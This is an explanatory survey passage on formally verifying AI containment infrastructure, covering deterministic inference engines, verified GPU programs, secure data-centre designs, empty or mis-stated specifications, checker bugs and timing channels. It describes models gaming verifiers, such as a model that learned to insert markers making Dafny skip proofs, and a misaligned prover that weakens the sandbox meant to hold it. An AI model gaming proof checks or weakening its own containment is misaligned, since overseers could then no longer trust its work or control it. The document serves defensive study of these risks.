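*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference engine designed to be deterministic. Its definition of determinism assumes a fixed model, hardware and settings. Two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must then produce bit-for-bit identical logits and tokens at every position that both replies reach, whatever else the server is doing.

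Ordinary servers fail this test because computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first sum, each 4 disappears in rounding. GPU programs often order their sums to suit the batch size, so a reply can depend on how many other people are using the server.

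Determinism includes a form of noninterference. Suppose user 3 sends the same prompt in two runs of the server, while user 7 asks about a secret document in one run and sends nothing in the other. The definition requires user 3 to get the same text in both runs, so the text cannot reveal anything about the document. However, the definition allows one reply to stop earlier than the other, and it does not cover how long a reply takes or the order in which the server answers requests. Shared caches can leak information through both timing and order.

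The proof has two parts. One covers the engine, about 14,000 lines of code written mainly in Rust and checked with Verus. Its central invariant is about the cache. Let *c*(*q*, *p*) be the stored result for position *p* of a text *q*, and let *K*(*W*, *q*, *p*) be what a model with weights *W* would calculate for that position with an empty cache. Then, for every text with results in the cache, including texts from requests that have ended:

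*c*(*q*, *p*) = *K*(*W*, *q*, *p*)

The proof shows that each step of the engine preserves this invariant and several others. It also shows that whenever the engine produces logits for a request with text *h* so far:

logits = Forward(*W*, *h*)

Forward is the result of running the model on *h* from scratch. No other user's text appears in the formula. The sampled token depends only on the logits and the sampler's state for that request, so the tokens also match.

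The invariant needs care because of how the engine searches for reusable results. Comparing a new prompt with every stored text would be slow, so the engine compares short numerical fingerprints called hashes. Two different texts can have the same hash, so if the engine relied on the hash alone, it might continue one user's prompt from the stored results of somebody else's document. Vosti uses the hash only to find candidates, then checks that the tokens and everything before them match.

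The other part of the proof covers the GPU programs. For matrix multiplication, which does most of the work, each row of the input *a* belongs to one token, and a batch contains rows from many requests. Qin and colleagues compare a batch with a run on a single row, *a*′. If both runs use the same weights, the output *b* must satisfy:

if *a*[*x*] = *a*′[0], then *b*[*x*] = *b*′[0]

An automatic analyser matches the operations in the two runs and shows that those affecting row *x* happen in the same order on the same numbers, whatever the other rows of the batch contain. The solver Z3 checks the details. Vosti makes this analysis possible by choosing its GPU programs and their settings at start-up, where most servers pick whichever variant is fastest for the current batch. It also rejects any configuration outside the verified set.

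Two popular inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, already offer modes meant to remove such variation. Qin and colleagues ran 784 comparisons on each of four configurations of these modes. Three of the four passed every comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Google's Gemma3-4B. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. In a simulated agent workload, it finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's special modes, but it was slower than SGLang's special modes and both engines' default modes.

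The engine proof has about 65,000 lines, and Verus checks it in under a minute on a large server. The definition of determinism takes only 168 lines, which someone could read carefully in an afternoon. Another 708 lines state what the engine assumes about operations outside it. The GPU programs needed 500 lines of contracts and no handwritten proof, but the analyser that checks them has about 17,000 lines and is unverified. People also have to trust the GPU, the compiler for the GPU programs, and the link between the two proofs. The proof about attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, assumes that certain numbers are finite, and Vosti does not check this while it runs.

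The largest gap is scale. Vosti runs on a single GPU, whereas the largest models need many. It also does not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights and may route it differently depending on the rest of the batch. Determinism is also a much weaker property than correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

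Even so, determinism could help a laboratory contain a model by making audits much more sensitive. The laboratory could log requests, rerun a sample on an isolated machine with the same hardware and settings, and compare the replies bit for bit. Any difference would mean that something other than the declared model, prompt and sampler state had influenced the reply, such as a fault, an intruder or interference by the model. On an ordinary server, harmless rounding differences would make such influences hard to detect.

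### Proofs about GPU programs

Researchers have tried to verify GPU programs for more than a decade. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recounts working on GPUVerify, a tool that proves the absence of data races. In a data race, two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order, and at least one of them writes to it.

A race always involves two threads, so the tool only has to prove that no pair can race, rather than reason about thousands of threads together. If thread *t* writes to position *t* of an array, no two threads write to the same place. If thread *t* writes to position *t*/2, rounded down, threads 0 and 1 both write to position 0, and a solver finds this pair immediately. The aim was to automate verification by proving one narrow property. Donaldson nevertheless moved on to fuzzing, after years of struggling to make formal methods work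 on large systems.

Qin and colleagues describe two newer tools that prove more. Volta checks whether an optimized GPU program computes the same function as a simpler reference version, and ProofWright verifies memory, threading and functional properties of automatically generated GPU programs. Volta works on PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs, and treats numbers as exact, so the two sums above would count as equal. That is reasonable when an engineer wants to know whether an optimization is mathematically right, but Volta could not establish the bit-for-bit agreement that Vosti needs.

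All these proofs depend on a formal semantics, an exact account of what each instruction does, including when one thread can see what another has written. Donaldson still uses formal methods to make the semantics of GPU languages more rigorous, partly because the definitions are small enough for these methods to work. This work deserves more attention than it gets, because a proof about a GPU program cannot be more reliable than the description of the GPU it is based on.

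There is much less published work on the accelerator itself. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, includes a case study on NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design. The case study deliberately covers only one module, the entry point for requests that configure the accelerator. That is a sensible place to start, because unauthorized requests have to pass through this module before they can affect anything else. But the module is a small part of NVDLA, which is itself far simpler than the chips that run frontier models.

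### Keystone and ARIA's call

The most ambitious plan for a verified inference server is Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. Donaldson and his collaborators started it in 2026 and have not yet announced results. They want to use AI and proof assistants to build inference software with machine-checked guarantees of correctness. Donaldson is particularly worried about flaws that would let someone take a server down or that would break the isolation between customers who share a GPU.

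He considers inference an unusually good target because it has a clean specification. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, calculates the next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The Keystone team would prove that a fast server refines this function despite its batching and caching, a proof that would fail for an engine that always returned zeros.

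Rounding makes this harder. The mathematical function uses exact numbers, and no real server computes it exactly. The team could specify one particular order of operations, which would tie the proof to a narrow set of GPU programs. Or it could allow a margin of error, but then it would have to show that small errors stay small through dozens of layers. Either is possible, but the choice determines how useful the theorem is. If the margin were wide enough to change the most likely token, the server could satisfy the theorem and still give different answers from the model.

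For containment, the most valuable part of such a theorem would be the guarantee that the server does nothing except calculate tokens from text. A model on that server could then affect the world only through its replies. Any system that acted on those replies would still need its own sandbox.

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds Keystone under a 2026 call for production-grade, security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their key properties. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects with combined funding of £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

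Donaldson quotes the call's reasoning that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is Kleppmann's argument about proof checkers, and it has the same limit, because a checker cannot establish that the specification is correct. Donaldson recommends that people carefully review specifications and test them, for instance by fuzzing.

He is more cautious about fully automatic tools, because a clever model does not reduce the number of states a program can be in. Solvers are also fragile. Amazon found that small, apparently unrelated edits could stop Dafny from accepting code it had already verified. An AI agent could take over the tedious work of repairing proofs, both after such edits and when the code itself changes. This matters a good deal for inference servers, because their developers are always adding optimizations.

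ARIA originally wanted to show that people could deploy AI in areas such as energy and supply chains through a restricted interface with quantitative safety guarantees. It changed direction because AI progressed faster than it expected and it no longer believed that developers would keep dangerous dual-use models from becoming openly available. Nobody can contain a model that anyone can download, so hardening the software that such models might attack is a reasonable response. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* focuses mainly on open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents produce verified software. If those tools work, they may do more for containment than any single component the programme funds.

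### RAND's design for a closed data centre

An AI company could also simplify the whole data centre, so that there is less to prove. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built centres that would protect trained models from theft, tampering and misuse by the most capable states. The target is Security Level 5, which Thiergart and colleagues define in their draft standard.

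The design divides the centre into separate parts, which RAND calls realms. Data passes between realms through formally verified protocols and over data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. One example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Components have only the features they need. For components that require high assurance, RAND recommends formal methods, from the initial concept down to the circuits.

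Choosing what those components must guarantee is a large task. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes using STPA, a safety engineering method, to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a state attacker. STPA starts from the losses people want to prevent and works towards constraints on each part of the system, which are roughly what a verification team needs as input. Comer and Young report that STPA helped settle arguments about security by bringing in users' needs, but that they could make its general results more precise only with help from subject-matter experts.

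RAND writes about outside adversaries, but several of its measures would also restrict a model inside. One-way links are the clearest example. In the small network where a download machine *D* sent data to a storage server *S*, one extra rule allowing *S* to reply to *D* opened a route to the internet. With a diode from *D* to *S*, changing a setting could not open that route, because no light travels back along the fibre.

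An inference centre has to send out answers, however, so diodes cannot seal it completely. They can separate the incoming link, which carries prompts and updates and lets nothing out, from the outgoing link, which carries only answers. The operator can then concentrate on the outgoing link and limit its speed. Take a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and a link that carries a million bits a second:

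8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days

The same link can carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a modest service. A cap like this relies on very little software. It does much less to prevent harms other than the loss of the weights, since a persuasive message or a malicious program may be only a few kilobytes long.

Verified protocols between realms would also restrict a model, provided their specification treats the realm containing it as hostile. A protocol designed only to keep strangers out might accept everything that comes from inside. Fixed software helps in both cases and keeps proofs valid for longer, because nobody is changing the code they cover. Vosti's fixed list of GPU programs would suit such a centre well. Restrictions on physical access, by contrast, protect mainly against people. They help contain the model only by making it harder for an outsider,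 or an employee acting for the model, to add a connection.

The defence against tampering also helps keep hostile models out of the data centre. An operator who installs a sabotaged model is installing a hostile one, even if the original behaved perfectly.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and argues that builders could start now with proven technologies. A coding agent that installs packages or searches the web could not do its usual work there, and a research team could not change its inference software every week. This seriously limits the design's use for containment, because laboratories probably run their newest and least understood models in those ways. The design is much better suited to a finished model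 with a narrow job.

### How security experts rank formal verification

Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a RAND report of the same name on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification ninth, behind priorities that included permission frameworks for agents (third), confidential computing (fourth) and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights (eighth). It was not among the six most cost-effective priorities. Modelling the threat of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on was fifth on that list, and it is useful preparation for any proof about containment.

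Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference* explains how confidential computing could protect users' data and model weights while a server is using them. The processor isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine and issues a cryptographic statement, called an attestation, of which program is running. A customer can check the attestation before sending any data. This helps protect against an intruder or a dishonest cloud provider, but it does not show that the program is free of mistakes. Confidential computing also does little to restrict a model that runs inside the protected area, and it may make the model's activity harder for the host to monitor. Proof and attestation work best together, because an attestation can show that a server is running the program somebody verified.

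The low score for cost-effectiveness may already be out of date, because Gekker and colleagues published the ranking in July 2026, three months before Anthropic announced its proofs about 123 libraries. Cheaper proofs would not necessarily change the ranking for importance, in which permissions came third. The failures that laboratories disclosed in 2026 suggest that this placing was about right.

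### Irving's forecast for the end of 2027

Nearly all the proofs about inference servers, sandboxes and hypervisors assume that a compiler, an operating system or a chip works correctly. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 people will have correct versions of the compilers clang and gcc, a version of Linux free of memory errors, and one fully verified chip. He adds a caveat about specifications written by AI, and he does not predict that Linux will be fully correct.

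There is a good case for leaving out full correctness. "No memory errors" is a short specification that means much the same for every program. Full correctness would require a precise specification of everything Linux should do, across its file systems, network protocols and thousands of drivers. No such specification exists, and many details of Linux's intended behaviour are defined only by its current behaviour.

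Compilers have a better-defined job, which is to produce machine code that behaves as the source code requires. According to Donaldson, the verified C compiler CompCert has 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages involved and 32,000 are the proof. AI can already write a fair amount of this kind of proof. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 6,000 lines of Rocq proof for a verified compiler over roughly 96 hours, with human guidance and an existing proof as a template. The central theorem covered programs that finish.

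Clang and gcc are much larger than CompCert, and their developers optimized them for speed without designing them to be proved correct. Checking each compilation, as seL4's toolchain does, may be more practical than proving the whole compiler correct. Alive2 does something similar for optimizations in LLVM, the framework on which clang is built, though only up to a bound. Users who had a proof that each of their programs was compiled correctly would not need a proof for the compiler. Whether that counts as a "correct clang" depends partly on the definition.

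Linux looks harder to verify. The best comparison is xv6, a teaching kernel that researchers verified with Claude Code, using about 240 lines of proof for each line of source. At that rate, ten million lines of Linux would need 2.4 billion lines of proof, about 13 times as many as Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. That volume is conceivable, but Linux also has far more complicated concurrency than xv6, works with thousands of devices and changes every day. A laboratory might get most of the benefit much sooner by verifying a version stripped down to what its sandboxes use, with the code frozen for months at a time.

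The value of a verified chip depends heavily on which chip it is. A small open processor would satisfy the forecast, but an accelerator would do far more for inference servers, and the NVDLA case study covered only one module. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes one formal-methods specialist who directs a fleet of AI agents and uses a proof checker to verify every mathematical claim. The author concludes that at the speed of AI, verification makes engineering more productive rather than slowing it down, but does not claim that others would get the same results.

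Chip designers also rely on commercial tools to check that a circuit matches its higher-level description. Donaldson and his collaborators fuzzed several of these tools and found cases where they accepted non-equivalent designs as equivalent. The tools' manufacturers have fixed the bugs, but an AI-written proof with a small independent checker would be a sounder basis for calling a chip verified.

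Irving's caveat applies to all three items. The formal definition of C++ or of a commercial processor would be very long, and AI would probably write most of it. Somebody could read the 168 lines that define determinism for Vosti, but hardly anyone would read 100,000 lines about a processor. People would have to test such a definition against real machines, and the tests could miss a rare mistake.

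As of December 2026, none of the three is finished. The compilers seem most likely to be finished on time, at least if checking each compilation counts. A stripped-down Linux without memory errors is plausible by the end of 2027, but the mainstream version would probably also need its maintainers to accept proofs in their daily work.

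## Proofs of the wrong property

A proof checker cannot confirm that a specification describes the real system or states what people wanted, which is why Irving added his caveat about specifications written by AI. The specification gap is the difference between the property somebody proved and the one people need. AI makes this old problem more pressing because one model can now write a program, its specification and its proof before anybody has read any of them.

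### Three faults in one filter

Suppose an operator wants a filter that lets an agent send at most 1,000 bytes in total:

```
send(m):
    if sent + size(m) ≤ 1000:
        transmit m
        sent = sent + size(m)
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

The specification requires *sent* ≤ 1000 after every call. If the programmer had compared *sent* with 1,000 without first adding the size of the new message, an agent that had sent 900 bytes could send another 500, bringing the counter to 1,400. This code would not meet its specification, so an attempted proof would fail.

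Suppose the programmer got the comparison right but forgot to update the counter. The counter would stay at 0, the proof would succeed, and the agent could send unlimited messages. The specification is too weak because it limits the counter instead of the bytes transmitted.

If the specification limits the bytes transmitted, the code above is correct as long as the counter keeps its value. But if the filter restarts every night and the counter goes back to 0, the agent can send 1,000 bytes a day. The mathematical model was wrong because it left out restarts. A proof would have exposed the bad comparison, but not the weak specification or the missing restarts.

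### Guarantees that rule nothing out

In the extreme case, a specification restricts nothing at all. A contract for a program *f* has this form, for every input *x*:

if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition. A program violates the contract only if some input satisfies *P* and produces an output that fails *Q*. No such input exists if every possible output satisfies *Q*, as with "the number of bytes sent is at least 0", or if *P* is never true. In both cases the checker is right to accept a proof, because the contract holds for any program.

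*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of an impossible precondition from a benchmark called FaithformBench. An AI model had to translate a deliberately false piece of reasoning into Lean: 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number, but 3ˣ is never 5 when *x* is a natural number. Because nothing satisfies the premise, Lean will accept a proof that the false conclusion follows from it. Someone who compared only the two equations with the original would find that they match.

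Software can detect many empty guarantees. The system in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other. The researchers added this test after an earlier check wrongly accepted a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. That check translated the statement back into ordinary mathematics and rated it faithful to the original, even though the statement's premises could not all be true.

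Chip designers have used similar tests for much longer. Their standard example is the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any design that never sends a request. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chips, describes the general method, which is to replace one part of the rule with "true", then with "false", and see whether the result changes. In a design that never sends a request, the rule still holds when "a grant" is replaced with "false", so the result didn't depend on grants. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces such tests to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues and notes that commercial tools for checking designs now include them as a standard step.

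None of these tests would catch the forgotten counter, because *sent* ≤ 1000 does rule some programs out.

### What a 99 per cent verification rate measured

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much AI-written proofs guarantee in practice. They work at the company Emergence AI and used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout. They ask three questions about a verified program, each a point at which verification can fail:

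- **Acceptance.** Did the verifier accept the proof?
- **Binding.** Does the program's contract refer to the separate specification that the proof is supposed to be about?
- **Fidelity.** Does that specification capture what the user asked for?

For the first experiment, they reproduced a method that other researchers published in 2025. A language model receives a programming exercise and writes a solution in Dafny. Dafny's verifier checks the solution, and its compiler translates it into Python. The team ran the method ten times on every exercise in three collections. The last two rows of the table are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

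| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Had a postcondition that used the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 99.1 per cent on HumanEval therefore measures how often Dafny accepted a program. Nearly 95 per cent of the accepted programs contained no guarantees about their results, so Dafny had mainly established that they were well formed and would finish. The cause was probably the example in the original prompt, which Claude imitated. The example had no postcondition, only a list of expected results that Dafny assumes are correct during verification and checks when the program runs.

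The programs themselves were mostly good, and 92.6 per cent of the HumanEval attempts passed the standard tests. The 1.9 per cent figure does not give the share of useful guarantees because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a sensible postcondition written directly into the program fails their binding test, while an empty one with the right name passes. The 5.3 per cent with any postcondition is a safer upper limit on how many programs had a proved contract about their output.

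Their second experiment used Emergence AI's own system, VCG, which rejects any proof that fails the binding test. The paper *VCG* reports that the company added this rule after an audit found that about 27 per cent of the components Dafny had accepted would fail it. On two collections of Rust exercises, VCG produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 11 and 15 per cent respectively failed hidden tests. These failures could come from wrong specifications, but also from faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

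A more direct check turns the postcondition into a small program and tries it on right and wrong answers. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, the postcondition accepts the wrong answer 0. The team applied this check, and a similar one for preconditions, to 1,316 VCG programs that had complete proofs and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 passed both checks. The rest, about 59 per cent, seemed to work but had specifications that did not match the task. This is the paper's most worrying result for anyone who plans to let AI write specifications for a sandbox, because the exercises were short and their requirements were clear.

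Other studies from 2026 report similar gaps. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5 per cent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 per cent of the time. They also describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the academic paper on Etcd's algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, likewise finds that AI translations into formal language are usually valid in form but often wrong in meaning.

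*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports better results for contracts that language models wrote for C functions. The preconditions and postconditions preserved the intended behaviour in 92 per cent of cases, but the VeriFast verifier accepted only 31.4 per cent of the results. Most of the errors came from the models' poor knowledge of VeriFast.

### Where people found bugs in verified systems

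Human experts also leave gaps in what they verify. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers even when messages arrive late or machines fail, which requires algorithms that are notoriously hard to get right.

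The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified algorithms. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, treated each read from the network as a whole request, and it crashed when only part of a request had arrived. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its shim layer used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages.

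Two bugs were in specifications. In a test program for Chapar, an assertion meant to check that a photo had arrived repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. The code did this anyway, but it still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this requirement, but an engineer who knew only that the system was "verified" could easily have assumed that it did.

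The other three bugs were in the verification tools. The worst made IronFleet's build program report success for any code, even code that asserted a falsehood, whenever the underlying solver crashed. The program stopped reading after a first message that listed no errors, so it missed the next one, which reported the crash.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in commercial use. Of the 555 bugs they found, 12 were in the corresponding algorithms. This count is not directly comparable with the one for the verified systems, because those were small research prototypes. But the verified part of each prototype held up very well, and most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code at its edges.

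An earlier study of compilers had found the same pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point, including the verified compiler CompCert, whose bugs were in unproved parts. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the study's finding that the proved part of CompCert had none of the optimization bugs found in every other compiler, even after about six years of processor time spent looking.

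In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* reported three bugs in libcrux, Cryspen's verified cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard, and one was in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. This is Symbolic Software's side of a public argument with Cryspen. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need.

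This history suggests that containment systems need the closest scrutiny where verified components connect to unverified software. In the PocketFlow project, those places would include the unproved code that turns a model's text into an action. In a verified filter, they would include the code that reads from the network and the code that runs after a restart.

### Keles and Dodds

The computer scientist Alperen Keles doubts that this kind of scrutiny will continue. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a bug report is easy to check because it describes one failure that anybody can reproduce. A proof, however, makes a claim about every case, and a mistake in a definition, in the model of the machine or in the prover can invalidate the whole claim. The checker verifies the proof, but reviewing the rest is difficult, and it might not get done.

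People used to trust the label "formally verified" partly for social reasons. Verifying seL4 or CompCert took years, experts reviewed the work and other researchers built on it, so anyone who published an empty specification would have lost their reputation. Even then, bugs remained. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which is far more than experts can review. Even proofs about compiled programs, which Keles welcomes, depend on models of the processor and of Linux that need checking. Keles wants people to stop calling software "verified" and instead say which properties of which program they have proved.

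Keles is optimistic about formal verification in general and objects mainly to how people describe it. The evidence from *Verified but Vacuous* strongly supports that objection. Keles's argument is weaker as a comparison with testing, because no number of bug reports can establish that a filter has no bugs left. Specifications also vary enormously in how hard they are to review, from Vosti's short definition of determinism to a complete description of a processor.

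Mike Dodds raises a more basic difficulty in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, published in June 2025. He distinguishes tasks that are difficult from tasks that are merely expensive. Verifying the compiler GCC would be expensive, but researchers know how to do it because they have already verified the compiler CompCert. Verifying a web browser is difficult because nobody can state precisely what a browser is supposed to do. Dodds believes that for most systems, nobody could write a precise and coherent specification even if they tried.

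Dodds lists five features of systems that have useful specifications. The specification is mathematically simple, helps people reason about the system, and describes a clear boundary between inside and outside. Designers and users also agree on it, and it changes little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have these features, and they are also where formal verification has succeeded.

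This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will soon verify all software, but a weaker one against verifying containment, because a sandbox's specification doesn't have to describe what runs inside it. Nobody can specify a browser, but "this virtual machine can write only to these pages" is short and precise, and it applies equally whether the machine runs a browser or an AI agent. Dodds himself gives memory safety as an example of a simple specification that a tool can enforce on very different programs. His argument applies more to an agent framework with hundreds of tools and to permissions for open-ended work, where people disagree about what an agent should be allowed to do and often change their minds.

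### Testing a specification

Short specifications are the best way to address both sceptics' objections. A proof of a property such as memory safety can still rest on a wrong model of the machine, but the property itself is hard to misstate. For more ambitious properties, an operator has to test the specification as well as read it.

One way to find gaps in a specification is to damage the program deliberately and see whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. If a damaged version still passes, the specification does not require whatever the disabled code did. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification, taking an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function it damaged. PocketFlow's pipeline has a gate of this kind, and Google DeepMind tested its Signal specification with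 real past bugs.

Another way is to prove something about the specification itself. The same researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the combined specification allowed a single request to add one to leave the counter at any value. No designer would have wanted that, and the result is much easier to understand than the specification. The researchers recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such tests.

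When a formal model describes existing software, Tolmach and Klaus suggest compiling the model into a program and comparing it with the original software by differential fuzzing. They also recommend producing the formal model with a fixed translation tool where possible, because correcting one rule in the tool corrects every formal model it produces, while a language model's mistakes have to be found one at a time.

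All these methods work better when the people or AI models involved make different mistakes. As Fonseca and colleagues explain, a verified component fails only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier also misses that particular bug. The chance of a failure is:

chance that the code has a bug × chance that verification misses it

If the code has a 5 per cent chance of containing a bug, and verification has a 10 per cent chance of missing it, the chance that a bug survives is 0.5 per cent. But if one language model misreads the requirements and writes both the code and the specification from that misreading, verification will almost always miss the bug, and the chance that it survives rises towards 5 per cent. For a containment boundary, it is therefore worth getting the specification from a separate source, even if a single model could write everything.

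### When the prover may be the model to be contained

So far the mistakes have been unintentional. But an AI company might ask a model to verify the sandbox that will hold that model or its successor. A misaligned model might aim to get the proof accepted while keeping the sandbox weak. Even a model without that aim can learn to cheat if its training rewards accepted proofs. Emergence AI reports that in early versions of VCG, the language model learned to add markers that make Dafny accept a statement without proof or skip checking it.

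Lean's official manual takes this seriously. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to deceive. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For those it recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. A person writes the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file.
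2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it.
3. It exports the finished proof as data and checks it again outside the sandbox.
4. It confirms that the proof is of exactly the theorem in the trusted file and uses only permitted axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof.

This prevents the prover from weakening the theorem without anyone noticing. According to the manual, people must still trust Lean's logic, its checker, comparator itself, the sandbox and the statement in the trusted file. An AI company would therefore need a sandbox it already trusts before it could check a proof about a new one. But the sandbox for building proofs can be much simpler, since it needs no network and can run on a separate machine that the company wipes afterwards.

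The checker caused the most trouble in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the checker. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Comparator would not have stopped a false proof that used this bug, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that the developers fixed several more faults in August, some of which OpenAI's internal models had found.

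Faults outside the checker can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few nonsensical lines that Lean's editor marked as a checked proof because of a bug in one of Lean's basic text-handling functions.

The main defence is a second, independently written checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents one, argues that ordinary testing is poor at finding this kind of bug because the bugs tend to occur in cases the developers never thought of. Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. According to Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the guarantee then holds if either checker is correct.

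Two checkers can still accept the same false proof. Nanoda did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could get past both programs by also using an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developer had only just corrected. In August, one false proof got past both through the same mistake, which Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean did not share. More checkers are appearing, including kiota, which its developer wrote from scratch. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* shows that it gave no wrong verdicts on the public tests, though it left a few undecided. An AI company can run every available checker on a proof about its sandbox, since checking a proof takes little work compared with finding it. An honest prover is very unlikely to stumble on a bug that all the checkers share. A capable model looking for one might have a better chance, and AI models have already helped find several of Lean's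 bugs. A company should therefore also recheck old proofs whenever a checker is corrected.

A dishonest prover could do the most damage in the specification and the hardware model, because no checker covers them. A human mistake in a long description of a processor might not affect the security proof, but a prover trying to weaken the sandbox could leave out exactly the feature that mattered. The prover should therefore not be able to write or change the specification, the hardware model or the list of assumptions. People should write these, if necessary with help from AI models unrelated to the prover, such as the one that found the errors in SafeJIT's description of the computer.

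A failed proof attempt is ambiguous even with an honest prover, and a dishonest one may not have tried. An accepted proof does not depend on the prover's honesty in this way, so the company should ask for proofs wherever it can. For a contract with precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*, it could demand two more theorems:

- There is an input *x* for which *P*(*x*) is true.
- For each deliberately damaged version *g* of the program, there is an input *x* for which *P*(*x*) is true and *Q*(*x*, *g*(*x*)) is false.

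A proof that some input satisfies the precondition would rule out an impossible precondition like 3ˣ = 5. Trying to prove that damaged versions of the program break the specification would expose the filter specification that limits only the counter. Suppose a damaged version, *g*, transmits messages but never updates *sent*. Because *g* satisfies the specification, no proof that it breaks the specification can exist, and the company would recheck the specification when it failed to find one. People have to choose the damaged versions, so any fault they don't think of will go untested.

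## Timing channels and hardware faults

A system can leak information even when its specification captures exactly what people want and its proof is correct. A proof of isolation covers only what its mathematical model of the machine includes, and most of these models, including seL4's, leave out time.

### What the model of the machine leaves out

A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes. Chip designers use that freedom to make programs faster without changing their results. A cache keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory. A branch predictor guesses which instructions a program will run next. In speculative execution, the processor runs those instructions early and discards their results if the guess was wrong, but by then they may have changed what the cache holds.

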